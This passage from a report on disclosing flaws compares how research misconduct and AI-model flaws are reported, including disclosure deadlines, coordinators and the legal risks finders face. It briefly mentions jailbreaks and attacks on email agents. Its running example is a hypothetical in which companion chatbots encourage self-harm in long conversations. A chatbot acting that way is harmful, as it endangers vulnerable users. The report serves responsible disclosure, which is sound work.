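In nine of the 55 corrections, the team found new errors or old ones that the journal had missed. One journal replaced an image without telling readers and added a notice only after the team complained. Journals often didn't tell the team what they had decided. An AI company could also introduce new flaws or miss old ones if it changes its model without asking the finder to test it again.

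The team cleared seven of its 250 original suspects after hearing from journals and authors or looking again, which is a good reason for finders to contact the recipient before assuming the worst.

Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these studies, *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, which tracked 891 papers they had reported to 206 journals since November 2017. They described each concern in detail, asked the journal to confirm receipt and wrote again if they had no news after six months.

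By April 2024, editors had decided 263 cases, or 30%. They retracted 152 papers, issued expressions of concern about 75, corrected six and took no action on 30. The team estimated a median wait of 38 months, allowing for the cases still open. Within a year, 13% of reports had led to a decision. Many of the open cases were recent, but editors had not decided 16 of the 62 that the team reported in 2020.

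Editors retracted or issued a warning about 86% of the papers they ruled on, which suggests that the reports were generally sound. The editors may have settled the clearest cases first, in which case the share will drop as they reach the harder ones. The team doubts this because some simple cases remain open.

Publishers differed greatly:

| Publisher | Papers reported | Cases decided | Estimated median wait |
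|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | 204 | 30% | 42 months |
| Taylor & Francis | 170 | 41% | 28 months |
| Springer | 154 | 33% | 25 months |
| Wiley-Blackwell | 125 | 30% | 34 months |
| Wolters Kluwer | 45 | 49% | 18 months |
| Termedia | 11 | 0% | No decisions |
| Karger | 9 | 78% | 7 months |

Karger's result is based on nine papers. But the same team sent every report, so much of the variation probably comes from how publishers handle reports.

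A quick acknowledgment doesn't mean that a case is progressing. *Fake paper identification in the pool of withdrawn and rejected manuscripts* describes a small test in which researchers wrote to the journals that had published seven suspect papers. Two journals replied. One editor responded within a day and promised an investigation, and the researchers heard nothing more. The other journal took 79 days to reply, but it had investigated and found no misconduct in the version it published.

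Journals follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics, which set no deadlines and recommend that the authors' own institution investigate. Shivantha and colleagues blame both features for delays. In 2023, a British House of Commons committee recommended that publishers respond within two months. An AI company should find such a limit easier to meet, because it already has the model, the logs and the staff who can change the product.

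### Why universities are slow, and how sleuths see it

Universities have better reasons for caution than AI companies do. *Barriers to Investigating and Reporting Research Misconduct* (2024), from the UK Research Integrity Office (UKRIO), an advisory charity, draws on a consultation with British universities, funders, researchers and publishers. Universities say little at first because some allegations are mistaken or malicious, and because accused researchers want a fair process that presumes them innocent. Universities also worry that sharing a suspicion could break data protection law.

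Staff have to fit investigations around other work, and outside experts are expensive and hard to find. Funders may each want different information at different stages. Publishers often need evidence from the university before they can correct a paper, but the university may consider it confidential. American officials have similar difficulties, and in COGR's *Who's Got Guidance*, a survey about the 2024 federal misconduct rules, they asked for more guidance on keeping records and handling complex investigations.

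Developers can reduce the number of flaw reports they have to answer by catching problems earlier. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*, about the American Society for Microbiology's use of image-checking software, argues that screening before publication greatly reduces the staff time spent on problems. Similarly, an AI developer that tests long conversations before release should receive fewer reports about them.

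Caution and caseload don't fully explain how little misconduct universities report. *Review of annual statements on research integrity from U.K. institutions in 2023–2024* (Bishop, 2025) found only 25 allegations of fabricated or falsified data in 117 statements. On PubPeer, 49 comments from 2023 described such data in papers with a British lead author, and another 28 described signs of a paper mill, a business that sells fake papers. A PubPeer comment is only an allegation, so the two counts are not directly comparable. But at four universities, the comments concerned senior researchers with several problematic papers, and none of the four had upheld a misconduct allegation in these cases.

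Bishop also asked sleuths and research integrity officers, the university staff who deal with allegations, what they thought of the system. In the *FAIRS Delphi Survey* (2025), participants rated their agreement with statements over two rounds. The first round had 95 respondents (37 sleuths, 33 integrity officers and 25 others), and the second had 79.

Sleuths and officers disagreed sharply about how common serious misconduct is, whether institutions respond to it adequately and whether institutions should regulate themselves. Respondents agreed that academic incentives damage research integrity and that the agencies involved should work together. The number of officers fell from 33 to 22 between survey rounds, while the number of sleuths fell by only one, so the survey is better evidence that the two groups disagree than of how much they disagree.

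Bishop concludes that the two groups work in "information silos" and need to rebuild trust. For example, an officer may know that a confidential inquiry is under way, while the sleuth knows only that nobody has replied for six months. Without breaching confidentiality, the officer could tell the sleuth that the inquiry is open and when to expect the next update. Taylor & Francis does something similar for readers with the "under investigation" notice on its website.

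AI companies have fewer excuses for silence than institutions that handle fraud accusations, because a report about a chatbot's behavior doesn't accuse a named person. They must still protect customers' conversations and the details of unfixed vulnerabilities, but they can do both and still give the finder a status and a date.

### When the developer doesn't answer

A finder who gets no reply can turn to a higher authority, though that may not help. *Quality of reports of investigations of research integrity by academic institutions* describes emails that researchers sent to the US Office of Research Integrity in October and November 2017 about work at an American institution. The office never acknowledged them. Japan's science ministry either didn't answer similar messages or sent brief replies promising a response that had not arrived when the paper was written.

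People who find software flaws can also go to a neutral coordinator such as CERT/CC, which accepts reports, including anonymous ones, about any company's systems. A coordinator may know whom to contact at a company that ignored the finder, and its name makes the report harder to dismiss. If a flaw affects several companies, the coordinator can keep them to one timetable and share necessary information among them. It can't order a fix, but it can publish a notice about the vulnerability, so a company can't keep the matter private by staying silent.

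For *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft's security response center helped the researchers notify the other providers, which would have been a large job for one academic. But Microsoft also sells access to AI models, so a rival might hesitate to discuss its own weaknesses with Microsoft, a problem that a coordinator with no product to sell avoids.

Coordinators and companies can also identify a flaw by its number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, so that everyone can confirm they are discussing the same one. Longpre and colleagues describe only two CVEs related to machine learning, but other researchers have obtained many more. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) reports flaws in AI agents that read and send email. The researchers contacted 67 vendors, 22 of which acknowledged the risk, and obtained 16 CVE numbers. The numbered flaws were still unfixed when the paper appeared, so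 the researchers withheld the numbers to avoid helping attackers.

Behavioral flaws don't fit this system well, because a CVE normally describes a vulnerability in an identifiable product. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* notes that even jailbreaks don't receive CVEs. The researcher with the companion-chatbot transcripts therefore has no standard number to give all three companies.

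CERT/CC's form covers vulnerabilities, and there is no clear equivalent for behavioral flaws. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AI Incident Database accept hazards and can record them publicly, but the FLARE-AI survey found no process at either for sharing reports with affected companies. Mozilla's 0DIN comes closest, since it accepts hazards and coordinates with vendors, but it is a bug bounty business, and a finder would need to check that it takes this kind of flaw. FLARE-AI delivers reports but leaves the follow-up to the finder.

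An existing coordinator could take on the work if it had contacts on developers' safety teams and enough money to rerun long conversations on each model. It would also need an agreed way to state how often a behavior occurs, to prevent each company from choosing the measure that suits it. Until a coordinator takes this on, the researcher's best alternative is to report to an organization that developers already have reason to answer, such as a consumer group with its own testers or a regulator with power over companion chatbots. The researcher should include the dated log with the transcripts, since it shows which companies had a chance to respond.

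## Setting the date of publication

A finder who gets no useful answer from a company can still publish. The finder can't change the model or order the company to change it, but customers, journalists and regulators may press the company to act once they know about the flaw. The prospect of publication can be enough to get the company's attention. A company that expects an article on March 1 has a reason to read the finder's report in February, but it loses most of that reason if it can choose the publication date.

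Publishing too early can hurt users, because attackers can exploit a published vulnerability until the company fixes it and users install the fix, which may take a long time. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes research on the timing of exploit code (working attack code). In about nine of the 15 months studied, attackers exploited vulnerabilities at a higher rate than defenders patched them. A behavioral flaw is much less useful to attackers, but a mistaken warning could still frighten lonely people away from a chatbot that helps them.

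A finder can publish immediately, publish on a fixed date, wait for the company's consent or stay silent permanently. Immediate publication warns users soonest but gives the company no time to prepare a fix. A fixed date gives the company time to prepare one and a reason to do so. If the finder needs consent, the company can prevent publication just by not replying. Permanent silence makes sense for a few details that would stay dangerous, such as a prompt that extracts weapons instructions from a model people have already downloaded, since nobody can recall those copies.

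### Deadlines in software security

In October 2000, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon announced that it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, even if no patch existed (CERT/CC, 2000). Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that 45 days is already hard for a large organization to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't realistically help. CERT/CC doesn't wait for a fix because other people often find the same flaw, and some publish it to force the company to act. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. If the company disagrees, CERT/CC also publishes the company's statement.

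Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software and hardware, gave companies 90 days to patch a flaw. From 2021, if a company released a patch before the deadline, the team waited another 30 days to publish technical details (Willis, 2021). The extra month gave users time to install the patch.

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra month and announced shorter deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) argues that language models now help attackers find the same vulnerabilities and use a patch to work out almost immediately how to exploit them. Secrecy therefore protects users for less time than it used to. The team was also finding several vulnerabilities a week in products where it had once found a few a year, so it no longer had time to negotiate over each one.

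The companies that receive Project Zero's reports warned that a sudden change could expose users to attacks on unfixed flaws. They also feared that staff would fix Project Zero's findings ahead of more serious flaws that had no deadline, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find vulnerabilities in other organizations' software. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines three days after Project Zero did, and for a similar reason: if one model can find a bug, another increasingly can too. Anthropic also admitted that it had missed its existing 90-day deadline for publishing some serious vulnerabilities, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days.

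| | Standard deadline | If attackers are already using the flaw | After a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner | No set waiting period |
| Project Zero | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | Follows a separate Google policy | No extra waiting period |
| Anthropic, for other organizations' software, from January 1, 2027 | 30 days for high or critical severity; 45 for the rest | 7 days | Usually 30 days before full technical details |

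A finder can also announce that a report exists without describing the flaw. In July 2025, Willis (2025) introduced a trial in which Project Zero publishes the company, product, report date and deadline about a week after reporting a flaw. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists a macOS flaw reported to Apple on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027. An attacker learns little from that entry, but customers and other companies that depend on the product know to expect an update.

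### Evidence that publicity speeds repair

The best-known study is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang. They used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to compare how quickly companies patched public and undisclosed vulnerabilities. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that chance stayed constant over time, a typical wait of 100 days would fall to about 40.

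This supports setting a deadline, but the study wasn't an experiment. Finders and coordinators chose which flaws to publish, and those flaws may have differed from the others in ways the statistics didn't account for. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post, reanalyzes data the team shared. In the raw data, from 2001 to 2003, companies took longer to patch the publicly disclosed flaws. The blogger suggests this was because finders reported the most severe flaws privately and companies fixed those first.

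The blogger then adjusts for severity and other factors, and concludes that patches took 35% longer when the finder told only the company. That looks mistaken, because a positive coefficient in this type of model normally means the patch arrived sooner, and the average coefficient for private reporting is positive. At average severity, the printed figures imply faster patches for private reports in 2001 and 2002 but slower ones in 2003. The blogger also calls the model's quality very poor, so the reanalysis neither confirms nor refutes the 2010 result.

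Evidence from scientific publishing also supports the finding of the 2010 study. Brookes ran an anonymous blog about suspect papers from July 2012 until legal threats closed it in January 2013. By then he had publicized problems in 274 papers and documented similar problems in another 223 that he never posted. The people who sent him the allegations had also copied in journals, universities and funders. *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (Brookes, 2014) reports that by December 2013, journals had corrected or retracted 23% of the publicized papers and 3.1% of the others.

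The comparison is fairer than most because the threats, not the quality of the evidence, determined which papers stayed private. However, many of the publicized papers had a few more months in which to be corrected, and the private ones tended to be older. Brookes also couldn't confirm that every journal had received the complaint. These differences probably don't explain a sevenfold gap, but they could have enlarged it. Even among the publicized papers, more than three-quarters were not corrected.

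Both studies suggest that publicity makes institutions act sooner, but neither involves AI or shows whether 30, 45 or 90 days is best. Publicity can make a developer try harder to fix a behavioral flaw, but it doesn't make the flaw easier to fix.

### When waiting protects people

Spectre and Meltdown are the best argument for delaying publication. These flaws in the design of computer processors could let one program read another's secrets. Project Zero reported them to chipmakers in June 2017, and the public learned of them about seven months later, in January 2018. Most computer owners could do little until chipmakers, operating-system companies and cloud providers had prepared defenses, but attackers could have used the details immediately. Silvanovich cites the two flaws as rare exceptions to Project Zero's deadline and says the team will make more when necessary.

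The case for prompt warning is strongest when people can protect themselves as soon as they know. Shivantha and colleagues describe a clinical trial that dominated the combined evidence behind guidelines on the fetal pillow, a balloon that lifts the baby's head during a cesarean section. The journal eventually retracted the trial, and the guidelines changed five years after the first concerns. Keeping the doubts quiet didn't protect any patient, and doctors could have treated the trial with more caution during those years if they had known.

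Publishing a chatbot's flaw can help attackers or users, depending on the flaw. If a prompt reliably gets a chatbot to give instructions for a biological weapon, publishing it helps an attacker far more than it helps ordinary users. But if a teenager's chatbot fails to send the safety alerts it promises, publishing that flaw lets parents stop relying on the alerts the same day.

### Transluce's policy for AI flaws

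Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses different rules for security vulnerabilities and behavioral flaws. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026), dated August 27, treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability only if it passes three tests:

1. People widely agree that the flaw is undesirable, and the finder can define it clearly.
2. Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful help.
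3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally tells the developer first about most ordinary security bugs and a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak that works across many kinds of dangerous request. If the system is already public, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, unless both sides agree to a longer delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Developers can't assume they will get the full 60 days. Transluce may also tell other developers whose systems could share the flaw.

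Everything else counts as a behavioral flaw, including flattery, deception and harm to users' mental health. For these flaws, Transluce promises neither advance notice nor a set publication date. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. For example, early publication may help customers choose a safer product without helping attackers much.

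The distinction between the categories makes sense because it depends on what a delay could achieve. But under the third test, a dangerous weakness with no feasible fix doesn't count as a security vulnerability, even though attackers could use it. Transluce handles this with an exception that lets it withhold information likely to cause more harm than good, such as details that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It expects to use this exception especially for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, because a developer can't patch every copy.

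Another exception lets Transluce withhold some of the prompts that exposed a flaw, so that it can check whether the developer has fixed the flaw itself. A developer that saw every prompt could block those particular prompts without solving the wider problem.

Transluce may also publish without notice if a developer has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. Advance notice would give a hostile company time to ban or threaten the finder before publication, and the exception gives other companies a reason to improve their policies. But it can also put users at risk, because attackers may learn of a vulnerability before the company does. A finder should use this exception for dangerous vulnerabilities only if telling the company would create a serious risk, and could ask CERT/CC to pass on the report instead. Transluce doesn't say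 whether a safe harbor that covers only technical vulnerabilities is enough. If it isn't, the exception could apply to several major developers.

Finally, a nondisclosure agreement can override the policy when a developer has given Transluce special access. Transluce promises to follow the policy's spirit as far as the agreement allows, but the agreement may leave little room to do so.

### Companies that ask finders to wait, and sleuths who don't

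Anthropic sets disclosure deadlines for other organizations but not for itself. From January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* normally gives the people responsible for a program 30 or 45 days before publication. They can ask for another 14 days if they are making progress. Anthropic intends to publish even if they never reply. But it asks outsiders who find a vulnerability in its own systems not to reveal even that the vulnerability exists until they receive written confirmation.

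Anthropic can fairly ask outsiders to wait while it prepares a fix, and it may well confirm quickly in practice. But it gives a volunteer who maintains free software 30 days for a serious flaw, while setting no limit for itself, a large company that can update its own hosted service. Anthropic could remove this inconsistency by applying the deadlines it sets for others to the reports it receives.

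The waiting rule may not cover the companion-chatbot researcher, because Anthropic's bounty excludes what its models write. If a company's policy is unclear about this, the researcher can name a publication date in the first report and ask the company to explain any objection in writing.

Sleuths can warn readers early by posting on PubPeer before a journal has investigated, or even before telling the journal. Early posting is safer there because nobody can use a duplicated image to attack the paper's readers. The main danger is that a mistaken sleuth will damage the authors' reputations, so a careful comment describes what is visible and leaves room for an innocent explanation. Aquarius and colleagues, who posted their own findings on PubPeer, acknowledge that a comment there doesn't by itself justify immediate action by an editor, who still has to decide whether it is right.

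Secrecy seldom protects the people affected by behavioral flaws in AI systems, just as it seldom protects those affected by these papers. But someone who finds an AI flaw has to publish more evidence with the warning, because readers can't check the claim by looking at one image.

### Choosing a date for three chatbots

Suppose the university researcher reports the self-harm flaw to all three companies on January 4, 2027. If the researcher applies CERT/CC's 45-day rule, the findings come out on February 18, whether or not the companies have responded. Until then, the companies can check the evidence and try changes.

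Transluce's approach could produce a much earlier date. The flaw isn't a security vulnerability under Transluce's definition, and the companies probably couldn't promise to eliminate it within a few weeks. People are having long conversations with the chatbots and could protect themselves if they knew about the risk. The researcher could therefore reasonably publish on January 4 itself, more than six weeks before the date under the 45-day rule.

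A better plan would be to publish in two steps. On January 18, after giving the companies two weeks to point out mistakes, the researcher could release a short warning. It would name the three products, explain that the chatbots sometimes encouraged self-harm in long conversations with a simulated user, and give the number of tests. It should advise users in distress to contact a person or crisis service and shouldn't describe any method of self-harm. The full paper could follow on February 18 with the transcripts, the companies' replies and the results of any new tests.

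The two-week period is a judgment rather than an established norm. The researcher should shorten it if there are signs that a real user is in immediate danger, and could extend it briefly if a company produces credible evidence that the tests were wrong. A company that is close to releasing a fix might deserve another two weeks before the full paper is published, but an upcoming fix isn't a good reason to postpone the warning, because people are still using the old version.

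The researcher should give all three companies the same deadline rather than wait for the slowest, and name them together in the warning, since a warning about only one could send its users to another with the same flaw. If one company improves its chatbot first, the researcher can say so and publish results for both the old and new versions. A shared jailbreak would need more caution, because details from the first company to fix it could help attackers use it against the other two. The researcher should withhold the working prompts until the others have had time to respond.

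The researcher should complete any repeat tests before sending the first report, since a company may close the account afterward. CERT/CC also advises finders to consider whether a nondisclosure agreement applies to them. An academic with an ordinary subscription probably hasn't signed one, but accepting a bounty or an offer of deeper access later could create a duty of confidentiality. Before accepting any such offer, the researcher should therefore get the company's written agreement to the January and February dates.

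## Preparing for lawsuits and harassment

Once the university researcher publishes a warning, the companies can object to its wording as well as to the tests behind it. *Defamation* law allows a person or company to sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Sleuths have faced this risk more often than AI finders have, because many sleuths' reports imply that a named scientist may have cheated. In the three sleuth cases below, no court or prosecutor found against the sleuth, but each dispute lasted more than a year.

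### Fact, opinion and fault

Each US state has its own defamation law. The appeals judge Thapar (2021) set out Ohio's test in *Carlo Croce v. David Sanders*, a case against a sleuth. The person suing must show that the defendant was at fault in publishing a false and defamatory statement of fact, and that the statement caused injury.

"The chatbot encouraged self-harm in 9 of 40 conversations" is a statement of fact, since anyone with the transcripts can check it, while "The company was careless" is an opinion. Courts generally protect opinions when the speaker discloses the facts behind them, because readers can then judge for themselves. Adding "I think" to an accusation doesn't by itself make it a protected opinion. If a researcher wrote "I think the company knew its chatbot was driving people to suicide", readers might assume that the researcher had seen internal documents, and the company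 could sue over that implied fact.

Under Ohio law, it is enough for the main point of a factual statement to be substantially true. Readers would think much the same of the chatbot if they learned that the researcher had miscounted and the correct figure was 8 conversations out of 40. But their view would change if they learned that the researcher had asked the chatbot for encouragement to self-harm and left that out.

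The degree of fault that a plaintiff must prove depends on who is suing. A private person usually has to show that the defendant was negligent, meaning they didn't take reasonable care to get the facts right. A public figure has to show *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was.

A well-known critic or executive who sues a finder may not count as a public figure. In *Carlo M. Croce v. David A. Sanders* (2020), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio treated a celebrated cancer researcher as a private person, although the researcher had compared his standing in his field to the Pope's. The researcher had written for specialist journals and had not joined any public debate about research misconduct. His critics had drawn him into one, and they couldn't use the publicity they had created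 to make their defense easier. A company that advertises its chatbot to millions of people would have more trouble claiming to be private.

### Why a weak case can last for years

A defendant's first chance to end an American lawsuit is a motion to dismiss. The judge decides only whether the complaint, if true, would amount to a legal claim, so the defendant generally can't win by proving the complaint wrong. *Our (First?) Day In Court* (Leif, Joe and Uri, 2024), by three professors whom a colleague had sued, compares a dismissal to an editor rejecting a paper for incoherent arguments before looking at its evidence.

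If the case survives, it moves to *discovery*, in which each side can demand the other's documents, emails and testimony. Discovery can take many months. The defendant can then ask for *summary judgment*, which ends the case without a trial if the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The loser can appeal.

In the US, each side usually pays its own lawyers, so even a defendant who wins can lose a lot of money. The cost may also discourage individuals from suing, but a large AI company can afford a long case much more easily than an academic can.

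### David Sanders and the duplicated images

Someone tipped off Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, about a lung-cancer paper from Carlo Croce's laboratory at Ohio State University. Several protein bands in one figure looked like copies of others. Sanders then found duplicated images or copied text in about 30 papers that listed Croce as an author, and he reported them to the journals under his own name. The journal that had published the lung-cancer paper replied that its experts disagreed about the image, and it took no action.

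Sanders then went to *The New York Times*, which published a front-page article in March 2017. The journal issued an expression of concern about the paper soon afterward. *The Lantern*, Ohio State's student newspaper, reports that Croce sued Sanders in April. Croce also sued the *Times* and his own university.

Croce argued that Sanders had falsely accused him of personally fabricating data. Sanders answered that he had criticized papers with Croce's name on them and had never claimed to know who altered the images. This distinction helped Sanders win. He had spoken of "they" and "a lab", and readers of the articles would have understood that many people worked on each paper. A local newspaper had reported that Sanders accused Croce personally, but Sanders denied saying so, and the courts wouldn't accept the article as proof of what he had said. Finders should therefore keep a written copy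 of what they tell journalists.

Sanders had also called the problems "routine". Croce objected that 30 papers out of more than 1,000 were too few to be routine. The trial judge thought the word was substantially true because the problems kept recurring, while the appeals court thought it was an opinion. Sanders won in both courts, but a finder can avoid this argument by giving the number of problems instead.

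The trial judge granted summary judgment in May 2020, just over three years after Croce sued, and the appeals court upheld it in February 2021. Sanders (2023), in *Science whistleblowers need better support*, writes that the case was active for five years, although the appeal ruling came slightly under four years after the lawsuit began. Purdue agreed to pay Sanders's expenses at least through summary judgment. The appeal took almost nine more months, so a researcher whose employer stopped paying at summary judgment would have needed another source of money for the appeal.

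Discovery helped Sanders by revealing that the researchers had privately acknowledged misconduct behind the first image after denying to the journal that anything was wrong. An AI company that sues a finder likewise risks having to hand over its own safety tests. But Sanders had to be careful what he wrote to colleagues, since the other side could obtain those messages too. He also learned that paid consultants had been working to discredit him and others. He found his university's lack of interest in work like his more damaging than anything else about the lawsuit.

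### Francesca Gino and Data Colada

Data Colada is a blog about behavioral science by Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons. In 2021, the three professors told Harvard that they had found evidence of fabricated data in four studies co-authored by Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studies dishonesty. Harvard investigated for about a year and a half, concluded that the professors were right, asked journals to retract the papers and put Gino on unpaid leave. The professors then published their evidence in four posts.

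Gino, who denies the allegations, sued Harvard and the three bloggers for $25 million in August 2023 (Shin, 2023, *Dishonesty expert accused of fraud sues Harvard and watchdog site*). Other researchers started an online fundraiser for the bloggers' legal defense. Sanders put the total raised at more than $300,000 by that October, and it later passed $378,000.

The bloggers asked the judge to dismiss the case because they had published the data and analysis behind their conclusions. The American Civil Liberties Union supported this argument in *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), warning that weaker protection for opinions would let lawsuits silence critics of powerful people. Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims on September 11, 2024, according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). Slashdot's *Court Clears Researchers of Defamation For Identifying Manipulated Data*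 summarizes the ruling as saying that conclusions about fabricated data can't be defamatory if evidence supports them.

This is about the best result a finder can hope for in court, and it still took 13 months. In July 2025, the judge also refused to make Gino pay the bloggers' legal costs, according to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025).

Gino's case against Harvard continued, and in November 2026 Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight remaining claims. The university had revoked her tenure in 2025. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*, notes that Joun did not decide whether Gino had committed misconduct. Joun also found that only hearsay supported her allegation that the business school's dean had made a secret deal with the bloggers.

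Later that month, Gino asked Joun to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) reports that the court has not entered a final judgment. Harvard is still countersuing Gino for defamation, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset to rebut the fraud allegations. Federal appeals normally have to wait for a final judgment, so she may still be able to appeal the dismissal of her claims against the bloggers.

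Despite the lawsuit, Data Colada has kept publishing evidence of suspected fraud, including a July 2026 post about a file in Gino's case.

### Elisabeth Bik and a criminal complaint in France

Elisabeth Bik, who led the survey of duplicated images in biomedical papers, lives in California. She also examined papers by the French microbiologist Didier Raoult, who became famous for claiming that hydroxychloroquine could treat Covid-19. She posted her concerns about duplicated images and research methods on PubPeer.

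In 2021, Raoult and his colleague Éric Chabrière filed a complaint with French prosecutors against Bik and Boris Barbour, a neuroscientist who helps run PubPeer. It alleged harassment, and prosecutors also had to consider accusations of threats, extortion and blackmail. The ethics committee of CNRS, France's national research agency, defended Bik that June in a statement describing how she had openly submitted her findings to PubPeer (COMETS, 2021).

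Prosecutors in Marseille decided there wasn't enough evidence to investigate Bik. She posted their letter on April 25, 2024, about three years after the complaint, and said she was relieved, according to Chemistry World's *Integrity specialist has no case to answer over blackmail, extortion allegations*.

American free speech protections couldn't stop a prosecutor in Marseille from considering the complaint against Bik. A finder who criticizes a foreign company may need a lawyer in that country, which an American defense fund or employer may not have planned for. Bik has also received threats over her work, and a favorable letter from a prosecutor doesn't stop them.

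### When the other side is a company

An AI developer is more like a company that sells a product than a scientist with a suspect paper. TC Heartland, which sells the sweetener Splenda, sued the researcher Susan Schiffman for defamation after she published a study of sucralose, Splenda's main sweetening ingredient, and talked about it in public. In *TC Heartland LLC v. Susan S. Schiffman*, Judge Eagles (2026) writes that Schiffman countersued over the company's online attacks on her scholarship and integrity.

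Schiffman won summary judgment on the company's claims in 2026, three years after the case began. *We need federal anti-SLAPP law* (2026), a legal blog post, explains that the ruling protects scientific conclusions as long as the data are not fraudulent, the scientist describes the data and methods accurately, and scientists legitimately disagree about the subject. The scientist's accurate summaries of a study are also protected, whether in an article or on a podcast.

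The university researcher should therefore make the same claims in interviews as in the paper. If the paper reports that the chatbot encouraged self-harm in long simulated conversations, the researcher shouldn't tell a podcast host that it "tells depressed people to kill themselves".

Cassava Sciences, a drug company, sued neuroscientists who had written to the US Food and Drug Administration with concerns about laboratory studies of its Alzheimer's drug. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Magistrate Judge/Zoologist Recommends Dismissal of Drug Company's Libel Claim Against Scientists* describes an early recommendation to dismiss the claim against them. The company had to show actual malice, and it tried to do so partly by alleging that people who stood to profit from a fall in its share price had donated to the website of Bik, a consultant in the dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy also reports that the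 court found this allegation too vague. A finder who accepts donations should still expect questions about the donors.

Careful wording helps less when a company sues over something other than defamation. X's lawsuit against CCDH relied on contract and data-access claims, so X didn't have to prove CCDH's research false. The judge dismissed the case about eight months after X sued, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk's X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*).

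A company can also pressure critics without suing them. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind the groups. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, not an accusation. To answer one, a small organization may have to pay a lawyer, and its staff may have to hand over private messages.

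The risk of being sued for reporting an AI flaw looks low, but no reliable count of such lawsuits exists. None of the lawsuits described here concerns a report about an AI model. The Copyright Office's 2024 inquiry found no hacking or circumvention claims against good-faith AI researchers, but it didn't cover defamation.

### Harassment and retaliation

Most of what researchers know about harassment comes from people in other fields. *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (Doerfler, Forte and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 17 people between August and December 2020, mostly academics, along with a few journalists and activists. Several had faced coordinated abuse, in which someone with a large following directs many people to harass one person. Harassers also published private information about their targets. Academics find this hard to prevent, because universities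 post their office and email addresses online.

The interviews show that harassment can change what researchers study and whom they work with. A computer scientist avoided contentious topics until reaching a secure senior post. Another worked alone on a risky project to keep students out of it. Two people, a postdoc and a doctoral student when the abuse happened, later became faculty members and deliberately avoided the work that had provoked it.

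The team looked for people who had experienced harassment, starting with personal contacts, so the study can't show how common harassment is. Many interviewees studied race, religion, gender or extremism, which may attract more abuse than software testing does. But some users are deeply attached to their companion chatbot and may resent a warning that could lead the company to change the chatbot.

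Retaliation can also come from the finder's own institution. Stefan Franzen, a chemist at North Carolina State University, challenged a paper in *Science* by two colleagues he had begun working with. RealClearInvestigations reports that his dean sided with the colleagues, saying the university could be sued, and later backed an investigation of Franzen for grant fraud. Two armed federal agents visited as part of the investigation, which cleared him. About a decade after he raised his concerns, the National Science Foundation barred the two colleagues from further federal funding, and *Science* retracted the paper a year later. Much of this is Franzen's own account, and the university didn't comment.

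Some sleuths also complain that people who distrust science use their findings to attack it as a whole. AI finders may face something similar if a competitor or campaigner quotes their work out of context. The university researcher can make this harder by also reporting what went right, such as the sympathetic and sensible replies in the first dozen messages.

Before publishing, the researcher should remove home addresses and private phone numbers from public pages where possible, and tell the department what to expect. A head of department who has already read the paper is less likely to panic when strangers call to demand that the researcher be fired. A colleague or friend can read abusive messages first and save any threats for the police. Reducing visibility may also help, but Doerfler and colleagues point out that young academics need people to see their work to build a career.

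### Choosing defenses before publication

| Defense | Cost to the finder | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Careful wording | Time, and perhaps a lawyer's fee | Doesn't stop a lawsuit or answer a contract claim |
| Anonymity | Loss of credit and some credibility | A leak, a court order or the company's logs may reveal the name |
| Employer's promise to pay (*indemnity*) | Usually nothing | May exclude unofficial work or an appeal |
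| Insurance | A yearly premium | May exclude professional work; rarely covers an existing dispute |
| Legal defense fund | Nothing, or the work of raising money | Depends on the fund's rules or on public sympathy |
| Early-dismissal law | A lawyer's fee, which the other side may have to repay | Varies by state and has strict procedures |

An employer's indemnity is probably the most valuable of these for academics, but they can't count on getting it. Purdue paid Sanders's legal costs, whereas Brookes had to pay heavy costs himself. Anonymity didn't protect Brookes from legal threats either.

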